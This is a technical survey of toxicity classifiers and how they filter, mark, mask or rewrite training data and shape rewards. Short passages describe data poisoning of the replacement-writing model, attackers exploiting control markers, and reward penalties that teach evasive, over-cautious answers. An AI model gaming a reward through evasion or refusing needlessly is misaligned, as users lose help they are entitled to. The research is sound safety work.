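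A classifier's size matters less than one might expect. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) compared models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model had the higher F1 on WildGuard data (0.79 against 0.74) and on ToxicChat (0.23 against 0.21). Both ToxicChat scores are poor, so the comparison mostly shows that a larger model did not help. The small model reached 0.69 on ToxicChat after the researchers cleaned and combined three training datasets.

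Published rankings of classifiers depend heavily on which policy was used to label the test data. On its developer's own benchmark, Iris had a higher F1 than all seven other models. On four public benchmarks of prompts with their original labels, its average F1 was 0.816, slightly below Shieldstral's 0.819. Ovalle and colleagues then removed the 16% of prompts whose labels two language models judged to conflict with the Iris policy, and Iris led by 0.941 to 0.874. The filtering was reasonable, since a classifier should not be penalised for following its own policy, but a developer with a policy that differs from both cannot rely on either ranking to choose a model.

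A developer should therefore compare candidate classifiers on their own data, labelled under their own policy. According to OpenAI, a conventional classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples will probably do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy as input. Training a classifier makes sense if the policy is stable and those examples exist. Otherwise, a model that takes the policy as input is the better choice.

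### Length and languages

Encoders often accept only short inputs. XLM-RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, fewer than 400 English words, while the answers in a fine-tuning set can be several pages long. Iris can process conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, according to tests by its developers.

Developers can split a long text into pieces and flag it if any piece scores above the cut-off, but this increases over-flagging. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of acceptable pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or 26%, of acceptable texts with ten pieces. The errors in one text are probably related, which would make the figure lower, but a cut-off chosen on short comments will still be too low for long answers.

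Classifiers also vary widely in their support for languages other than English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for judging chatbot answers in several languages. Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.4 (out of 100) in English to 46.8 in Arabic, and WildGuard fell from 74.5 to 44.4, while the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode fell only from 78.4 to 77.2. Iris is meant only for English. The guard model that Singh and colleagues describe had training data in 12 languages, but their annotators labelled the image examples in English before translation, so it may be worse at recognising insults that have no English equivalent.

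### What a score means

A toxicity score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the text is toxic only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts with that score break the policy. A classifier can rank texts well without being calibrated, and a calibrated classifier may no longer be calibrated on data with a different base rate of toxic text.

Perspective API shows how large the difference can be. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 is exactly right for such a dataset. The odds that a text with this score is toxic are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a fine-tuning set where only 2% of the texts are toxic, the odds before looking at the score are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. If the toxic and acceptable texts are otherwise of the same kind, the odds for that text are therefore

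(0.7 / 0.3) × (2 / 98) = 0.048,

which is a probability of 4.5%. At a score of 0.9 it is still only 16%, and it reaches 50% at a score of 0.98. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as an example of the cut-offs that researchers chose ad hoc and often did not report.

Perspective had other limits that matter for fine-tuning data. It scored each text without its context, so an answer that quoted an insult got the same score whatever the user had asked. It also scored only the first 501 characters, roughly 80 words, so an insult in the third paragraph of an answer had no effect on the score. The published documentation did not mention this cut-off.

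Scores from other tools need the same scrutiny. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* calls the model's scores calibrated, but its developers duplicated positive examples in training to balance the two answers, which can make scores too high. A developer can check this by having people label a few hundred texts with scores around 0.7 and counting how many break the policy. If the scores are calibrated, about 70% should.

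The cut-off is harder to adjust for models that reason in writing before giving a verdict. Their reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time they write it, so their scores tend to be very close to 0 or 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, caught 87.3% of harmful requests in the Iris benchmark when it was allowed to flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%. Too few of its scores fell in the middle for a higher cut-off to separate the wrong flags from the right ones.

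### Versions, and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without fixed version numbers or a full list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A developer who labelled half a fine-tuning set before such an update and half after it would have applied two different standards.

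Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, but it mentions that Perspective has inspired various tools.

Some forum operators are moving to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, on the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, Falco (2026) answered a question about replacements by recommending the software's AI and automation features. Researchers, however, want to compare new results with old ones, so Hartmann and colleagues advise them to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference. They are sceptical of OpenAI's free moderation service as a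 replacement because its name, "omni-moderation-latest", can refer to a new model at any time.

To reproduce a label, a developer needs the policy text, the reasoning setting and the cut-off as well as the downloaded model. Storing the raw score with every example lets the developer change the cut-off later without running the classifier again.

### Calculating the number of wrong flags

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples, 2% of them toxic. The classifier has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable examples.

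There are 2,000 toxic examples, so the classifier flags 1,600 and misses 400. It also flags 3% of the 98,000 acceptable examples, which is 2,940. Of the 4,540 flagged examples, only 1,600 are toxic, a precision of 35%. A developer who deletes everything flagged will remove almost two acceptable examples for every toxic one.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags,

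precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

On a test set that is half toxic, the same classifier has a precision of 96%. A developer who sees 96% in a model's documentation should ask for the test set's base rate, or preferably for *r* and *f*, and then recalculate precision for their own data. *r* and *f* can also change if the developer's texts differ in kind from those in the test set.

### Moving the cut-off

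Raising the cut-off reduces wrong flags but misses more harmful content. The middle row of this table is the example above. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier.

| Cut-off | Recall | Acceptable texts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 1% | 1,200 | 980 | 800 | 55% |
| Original | 80% | 3% | 1,600 | 2,940 | 400 | 35% |
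| Lower | 90% | 10% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 200 | 16% |

As the cut-off falls, the number of wrong flags for each extra toxic example caught rises quickly. Lowering it from the higher setting to the original one catches 400 more toxic examples and adds 1,960 wrong flags, about five for each. Lowering it again, from the original setting to the lower one, catches only 200 more and adds 6,860, about 34 for each.

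Real classifiers show a similar pattern. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests when Ovalle and colleagues allowed it to flag 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when they allowed 10%. In a set of 100,000 requests, of which 2% are harmful, the higher limit would add 200 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones.

The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If keeping a toxic example does *k* times as much damage as deleting an acceptable one, the developer should delete an example when its probability of being toxic is above 1 / (1 + *k*). For *k* = 10, this is about 9%. If the classifier's score assumes that half of all examples are toxic, but only 2% are, the matching cut-off on that score is about 0.83. Nobody can measure *k* precisely, but estimating it forces the developer to give a reason for the cut-off, which using a default of 0.5 does not.

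The right cut-off can also differ between categories and languages. A developer may accept more wrong flags to catch threats against a minority than to catch mild rudeness, and Ovalle and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs to allow for this. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so a single cut-off could not treat the two languages alike.

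### Using two classifiers in sequence

Developers can reduce wrong flags without running an expensive model on every input. OpenAI first runs small, high-recall classifiers, then sends what they flag to its policy-reading model. In a related approach, *SafeRoute*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, uses a small guard model for most inputs and a larger one for the difficult ones.

In the example with 100,000 texts, the second model would read only the 4,540 flagged ones. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones. This leaves 1,520 correct flags and 294 wrong ones, so precision rises from 35% to 84%.

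Recall falls slightly, from 80% to 76%, because the second model can reject correct flags but does not check the 400 toxic texts that the first one missed. The first model's cut-off should therefore be low. The two models should also be trained on different data, since a second classifier trained on the same labels may repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Finding enough toxic examples

All these calculations require an estimate of recall, which takes many labelled texts when toxic content is rare. A random sample of 1,000 texts with a base rate of 2% contains about 20 toxic ones. If the classifier flags 16 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

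OpenAI faced a more extreme version of this problem when it built its moderation service in 2022. Only 0.017% of a sample of user prompts contained hateful threats. The method that Markov and colleagues used to find rare cases is still useful, although the models from that time are obsolete. They scored a large random sample of user data with their current classifier, then selected texts for labelling. They chose some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, and the researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

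They compared this method with random selection over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. Hateful content made up 0.17% of the randomly selected texts (about 3 per round) and 3.09% of those chosen with the new method (about 62 per round). For hateful threats, the increase was 22-fold. The classifier trained on texts chosen with the new method also improved more in every category than the one trained on randomly selected texts.

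The same selection would badly overstate the base rate, because about 40% of the chosen texts broke the policy, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Developers should therefore measure the base rate and the share of wrong flags on the random texts alone. They also need a separate sample for any users they particularly want to protect, because guard models can, for example, have much lower recall on young people's chats.

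To estimate how much harm the classifier misses, annotators have to read unflagged texts, and in the worked example only about one in 240 of these is toxic. Many of the missed texts probably score just below the cut-off, so annotators can find them faster by reading more texts from that range. The estimate still holds for the whole dataset if the developer weights the toxic share found in each score range by the number of texts in that range. The sample must also include some texts from the very bottom of the scale, because a polite stereotype can score close to zero.

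## Removing, marking or rewriting flagged examples

Suppose a classifier flags the earlier note to a noisy neighbour because it contains the word "moron". Deleting the example removes the insult but also loses a usable note. The developer could instead keep the example and mark it as toxic, train on every word except the insult, or replace the answer with a polite one.

These methods differ in what they do to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. An ordinary fine-tuning example has a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, and its loss is

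*L*(*x*, *y*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*).

Here *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to token *t* of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum runs over all tokens in the answer. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities, so training on the note makes "moron" more likely after similar prompts.

### Deleting examples

Deletion leaves flagged examples out of the total. If *f* is 1 for a flagged example and 0 for any other, training minimises

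Σ (1 − *f*) *L*(*x*, *y*)

over the whole dataset. This is the simplest method, and it works best when the developer has plenty of similar examples to spare. Wrong flags cost good data, often from speakers of minority dialects. Examples that the classifier missed stay in at full weight, and a few of them may be enough to matter.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, then repeated the training with 66 unsafe examples from the XSTest-response safety dataset mixed in. One unsafe example in the study explains how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. GPT-4o rated the trained models' answers to held-out prompts from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 5 as unsafe. Adding the unsafe examples, which made up less than 0.7% of the data, raised the share of unsafe answers on XSTest from 62% to 86%.

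The effect was smaller with unsafe examples from two other datasets. Unsafe answers rose from 32% to 41% on ToxicChat and from 56% to 60% on JailbreakBench. Two models with about a billion parameters also got worse on all three datasets. The XSTest figure is less reliable than it looks because the held-out set had only 10 prompts. The published percentages are consistent with five answers per prompt, which would mean that unsafe answers rose from 31 to 43 out of 50.

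Jiao and colleagues also tested deletion. They ranked the training examples with several methods. For each ranking, they removed the top 30 examples and retrained the model, so at least 36 of the 66 XSTest examples always remained. Removing the 30 that the guard model WildGuard ranked highest left unsafe answers at 86%, while removing the 30 chosen by LESS reduced them to 72%. LESS compares the change each example would make to the model's weights with the changes that known unsafe examples would make.

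This might mean that some unsafe examples do more damage than others and that LESS is better at finding them. However, the results are noisy. On ToxicChat, deleting WildGuard's top 30 brought unsafe answers down to 27%, below the 32% for the model trained without any unsafe examples.

LESS also did not reliably distinguish unsafe answers from refusals of unsafe requests. When the researchers added such refusals to the training data, its average detection score for the 8B model fell from 0.63 to 0.37 (out of 1), while WildGuard's fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Fine-tuning sets often contain refusals, so a guard model is better for deciding what to delete.

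### Marking examples

A developer can keep flagged examples and put a control token before them, which is a short marker showing what kind of text follows. The loss for each example becomes

−Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *c*, *x*),

where *c* is one marker for flagged examples and another for the rest. After training, the developer puts the clean marker before every prompt.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an existing version of this method, in which each pretraining text starts with a sentence labelling it as toxic or non-toxic. It reduced the toxicity of a small model's output, measured by Perspective scores scaled to 0–100, from 41 to 19 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, but only from 31 to 30 on RealToxicityPrompts.

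In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a special token at random points in harmful pretraining texts, so that the model learned to predict it wherever the text was harmful. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several continuations and drops those after which the model is likely to predict the token. They report that adding the token only during fine-tuning is much more fragile, because its association with harmful text breaks down when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

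The opposite design trains the model to respond to a marker without writing it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes such an experiment in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers left the marker out of the loss, and the model was markedly safer than one trained to predict the marker as well, though they do not know why.

In fine-tuning, the marker can be an ordinary instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction, which the developer leaves out after training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this "inoculation prompting" on Llama 3.1 8B in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They altered 5% of the training data to teach unwanted traits such as overconfidence, and adding the instructions substantially reduced how much the model learned those traits. They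 did not test toxicity, so the result is only suggestive here.

Marking suits a developer who wants the model to know what toxic text looks like and who controls how people use the model. It is a poor fit for open-weight models. As Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, the model has still learned to produce toxic text, and an attacker who works out the markers can use them to make the model produce it.

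### Leaving flagged words out of the loss

Loss masking keeps the whole example in view but does not train the model to write the flagged part. If *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, the loss is

−Σ (1 − *m*<sub>t</sub>) log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*).

The model still reads "moron" in the note and learns from the sentences that follow, but training does not make the word itself more likely. A stricter version, unlikelihood training, adds

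−Σ *m*<sub>t</sub> log(1 − *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*)),

which actively lowers the probability of flagged tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of the new loss on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its pretraining data. They continued its pretraining on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents, and used a classifier that scores one sentence at a time. Ordinary training on this mixture made the model's output much more toxic. Training with either version of the new loss produced far less toxic output than ordinary training, and the model's internal activations separated toxic from harmless comments better. The model that had never seen the Reddit documents wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at distinguishing toxic from harmless comments. The advantage of the new losses remained after fine-tuning on 150,000 ordinary examples.

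Wrong labels do more harm under unlikelihood training than under masking. If a few harmless words are wrongly flagged, masking only stops the model from learning from them, while unlikelihood training teaches it to avoid them. Wang and colleagues therefore masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001 but applied unlikelihood training only to sentences scoring above 0.99. Even so, unlikelihood training made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. It is best used only for labels that are almost certainly right.

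In their only fine-tuning experiment, they trained the model on facts about invented authors and flagged the authors' names. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34% of answers contained a name, compared with 4% after masking and 1.5% after unlikelihood training. Fully correct answers also fell, from 28% to 21% with masking and 22% with unlikelihood training. This shows that masking can suppress particular words in fine-tuning, but a name is much easier to mark than an insulting tone.

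Bhalla and colleagues found that removing individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits that are spread across a whole answer. A condescending answer or a polite stereotype may contain no single word to mask. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tries to address this by estimating how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity, then suppressing the effect of the worst ones. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in an untreated model, across pretraining and fine-tuning. For removing knowledge, filtering tokens seems to work better than filtering whole texts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge during pretraining and preserved more of the model's other capabilities when they filtered tokens instead of documents.

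### Rewriting answers

Replacing a toxic answer *y* with a safe one, *y*′, changes the loss to *L*(*x*, *y*′). This is the natural choice when the prompt *x* is worth keeping. Toxic prompts can be worth keeping because users will send the finished model toxic messages, and it cannot learn how to reply to them from a dataset that contains none.

A language model usually writes the replacements, so they need checking too. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful web pages with added context, and also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. One original page is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and a child, and its opening mentions "a postcard from a long time ago" without the place or year. A model trained on this gentler text may learn less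 history. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes a more conservative method that steers the rewriting model away from toxic words while trying to preserve the meaning.

The developer can also keep the toxic answer as an example of what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

−log σ(β [log(*p*(*y*′ | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*′ | *x*)) − log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*))]).

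Here *p*<sub>0</sub> comes from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), and β controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss falls when the safe answer gains probability relative to the toxic one.

### Optimus: replacing answers with an imperfect classifier

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) combined replacement with DPO and tested how well the combination works with a poor classifier. They based their own labels on the tendency of Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model, to refuse. They showed it each conversation and asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, yes or no. If the probability of "no" was at least 50%, they labelled the example toxic. This method needs no labelled training data. On the study's own test data, half of which were toxic, it reached an average F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for OpenAI's moderation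 service and 0.70 for Perspective.

For each flagged example, Llama 2 Chat wrote an empathetic reply to replace the toxic one. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on the repaired dataset, then ran DPO with the new reply as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

They used two mixtures of friendly small talk and toxic conversations. In the first, 30% of the examples were offensive replies such as insults and threats. In the second, 10% were replies harmful only in context: agreeing with a toxic message, giving a biased opinion, or ignoring signs that the user is in distress. The table shows what percentage of replies to toxic messages were toxic for Llama 2 Chat 7B.

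| Treatment of the training data | Offensive replies, refusal-based labels | Harmful in context, refusal-based labels | Harmful in context, Perspective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples to begin with | 8.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Toxic examples left in | 50.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Deleting flagged examples | 28.2 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Replacing flagged answers | 7.1 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| Replacing flagged answers, then DPO | 1.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |

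Deletion removed only part of the problem, even with the best classifier. With the refusal-based labels, replacement did better than training without toxic examples, probably because the small talk contained no toxic messages for the chatbot to practise answering. With Perspective's labels, it did somewhat worse. The DPO stage mattered most when the labels were poor. Perspective flagged only 20% of the replies that ignored a user's distress, yet the full method still brought toxic replies below the level of the model trained without toxic data. DPO was not enough by itself, since 31% of replies were toxic without the replaced answers in the fine-tuning data.

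Cheruvu and colleagues then reduced their classifier's recall for one kind of harm at a time. When recall was 15% for biased opinions, 13.6% of all replies were toxic, and when it was 15% for ignored distress, 9.8% were. For agreement with toxic messages, the largest group, 46% of replies were toxic at 15% recall and 28% at 45% recall. The researchers conclude that Optimus tolerates extreme bias in a classifier, but this holds only if the classifier misses one of the smaller groups. No method can replace answers that haven't been flagged, and DPO generalises only partly from the flagged answers to the rest.

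They also compared Optimus with StarDSS, which uses a guard model to score an answer piece by piece and weights the loss by those scores. StarDSS left 54% of replies toxic on the second mixture. They believe this was mainly because the guard model misjudged the relevant passages. One of the three StarDSS training runs failed altogether, so the result may understate how well the method can work.

The method and these results have other limitations. The classifier that judged the replies had a recall of only about 60%, so the true rates of toxic replies are probably higher throughout the table. The chatbots were old and small, and few real fine-tuning sets are 10% or 30% toxic. Optimus also roughly doubled the training time, from 1.2 to 2.5 hours, not counting the time spent writing the replacements. Someone who controls part of the data can also attack the model that writes the replacements.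 In one test of this attack, the model wrote toxic replacements for about a tenth of the manipulated conversations, and 17% of the trained chatbot's replies were toxic. A developer who uses this method should at least run the replacements through a second classifier.

### Whether to delete toxic text from pretraining data

Deleting toxic text from pretraining data may make a model harder to detoxify later. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that such filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Building on this result, Li and colleagues suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text mixes up its representation of toxicity with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities.

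To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of clean text stayed the same, and the 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. These are the toxicity scores on ToxiGen, where lower is better.

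| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment worked better on it. The gain was large for steering and DPO but under two points for ordinary fine-tuning, which most developers would try first. The benefit for steering peaked at 10% 4chan text. Strong steering also made the 4chan model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

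Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

The paper calls this a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic pretraining text, but that claim is too strong for a study of one-billion-parameter models trained twice per mixture. The 4chan models also saw more text in total, and the study had no comparison models trained on extra harmless forum posts. An experiment by Wang and colleagues partly addresses this gap. Their model got better at recognising toxicity after training on toxic sentences, but not after training on harmless Reddit sentences.

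Later work gives clearer support for rewriting toxic text than for keeping it unchanged. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The others had learned from rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, not from the raw pages alone, so the comparison shows that deletion did worse than rewriting, but not whether it did worse than leaving the pages unchanged. Maini and colleagues, who developed these interventions, reduced successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% with the full set, which included filtering, rewriting and tags.

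The best evidence for deletion comes from work on limiting a model's knowledge of biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing related text from pretraining data gave lasting protection, even when someone later tampered with the model. The paper also notes that filtering does not seem to give this protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model needs specific facts to help with a biological weapon but can form an insult from ordinary words.

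In a related experiment on text about AI systems rather than toxic text, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding good examples helped more than deleting text. The unfiltered model chose the harmful option in 45% of test scenarios. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, while adding invented stories and articles about AI behaving well reduced it to 9%.

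This evidence comes from pretraining and does not justify keeping toxic answers in a fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer, and in both *DATE-LM* and *Optimus*, unsafe answers in the fine-tuning data made models less safe. The sensible course is to keep toxic prompts, pair them with good answers, and use the toxic answers only as rejected examples or with their loss masked. Even a perfectly cleaned set does not guarantee a safe model, because some harmless-looking examples can also weaken safety.

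### What developers say they do

Developers tend to disclose less about filtering than researchers would like. Wang and colleagues note that the 2024 reports on Llama 3 and Gemma mention removing toxic or otherwise harmful text from the pretraining data but do not give the exact criteria.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers created safety examples for fine-tuning by giving a model their safety policy along with each request and having it write several answers, including its reasoning. A second language model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning to remove recitations of the policy, and the developers trained Beam without the policy in the prompt. They repeated this process, each time looking for prompts that made the latest model fail and adding them to the data. Safety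 examples made up 1.6% of the final dataset for this stage.

Here the label determines which newly written answers go into training, and the judge checks for over-caution as well as harm. A filter that checked only for harm would keep every needless refusal, and the model would learn to refuse too often.

The first Apertus project used a language model to label and filter an existing fine-tuning set. Olmo 3's developers also added many safety examples. Tice and colleagues, who reused the data, report that 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations in one Olmo 3 fine-tuning set are about safety. Adding safety examples does not guarantee a safe model either. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Olmo 3's preference data left a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after the previous stage, so developers need to test for safety after each stage of training.

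## Using classifier scores as a training reward

Classifiers can also score the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers, often eight, to each prompt. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The simplest reward is a classifier's probability that the answer is non-toxic. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), most of the models trained this way wrote toxic text no more than 2% of the time, according to the same classifier that supplied the reward. But a platitude is also non-toxic, so developers usually add a second score. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which covers rewriting toxic sentences, adds a score for preserving the original meaning.

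For a chatbot, the second score usually measures helpfulness and comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a number *R* and is trained so that σ(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>) estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second. People should prefer an answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time.

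### How a toxicity penalty teaches evasion

Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus twice the toxicity score, and a user asks about the history of an ethnic slur. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Helpfulness | Toxicity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the word's history and quotes it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Says vaguely that the word has a painful past | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |

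Whenever a good answer has to contain words that the classifier scores as toxic, a vague answer that avoids them gets a higher reward, so training makes the vague answer more likely. After enough such prompts, the model may learn to avoid the whole subject.

The better answer gets the higher reward only if the weight on toxicity is below (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.05), or about 0.86. But a lower weight also reduces the penalty for real insults. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a weight that changed during training.

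### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the method with the changing weight, separates helpfulness from harm from the start. Crowd workers ranked answers separately for each and marked every answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

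The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, *R*. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, *C*, which gives harmful answers positive numbers and harmless ones negative numbers. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the aim is to

maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] subject to E[*C*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over prompts *x* and the model's own answers *y*, and *d* is the limit on harm. In practice, training maximises the average of

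*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ(*C*(*x*, *y*) − *d*)

and keeps adjusting the weight λ. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. When it is below, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. If the toxicity score served as the cost in the slur example, the full history would start to win once λ fell below 0.86.

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot this way for three rounds, with new labels in each round and new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of answers that crowd workers marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also found the final model more helpful. When the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. This may be because a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels has not learned which of two unsafe answers is worse.

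Safe RLHF's limit applies to the average cost, so a few very harmful answers can be offset by many harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability, or with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

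### Preference pairs ranked by a classifier

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the classifier before training instead of during it. The developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, scores them, and pairs a less toxic answer *y*′ with a more toxic one *y*. The DPO loss given earlier can be shortened to

−log σ(β[*a* − *b*]),

where *a* is the logarithm of how many times as likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and *b* is the same for the rejected answer. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, *a* − *b* is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The function σ converts the gap into a probability that the preferred answer wins.

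Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they paired the reply that had the lowest toxicity score with the one that had the highest. After DPO on these pairs, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. This is weak evidence, since they trained the model once, tested it on 100 comments, and graded it with the same classifier they had used to choose the pairs.

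If all five replies are polite, the difference between the lowest and highest scores is mostly noise. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) therefore keeps a pair only if the preferred reply scores at most 0.5 on Perspective and the rejected one scores at least 0.3 higher. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) changes the loss so that some pairs require a larger gap in probability than others. In two of its experiments, with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the new loss reduced it by almost half.

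*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes another variant, which allows for wrong labels. It gives the pair as labelled a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed pair a weight of ε, so a developer who expects one pair in ten to be mislabelled could set ε to 0.1. This helps with random mistakes, but not if the classifier consistently ranks evasive answers higher, as it would in the slur example, where ranking by toxicity alone puts the vague answer first.

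DPO on English toxicity pairs can also reduce toxicity in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on 24,576 English pairs and tested them in 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. For the small model mGPT, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, but the text became less fluent and less varied. They also cite research showing that DPO suppresses the internal activity that leads to toxic text but doesn't remove the model's ability to write it.

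### Rewards from written rules

The reward can also be based on a written policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses one that specifies which requests the model should refuse and which it should answer. The policy lists a dictionary's note on the first recorded use of a slur as acceptable content.

A language model then grades each answer by responding to simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer refuses, apologises or criticises the user. The total reward is

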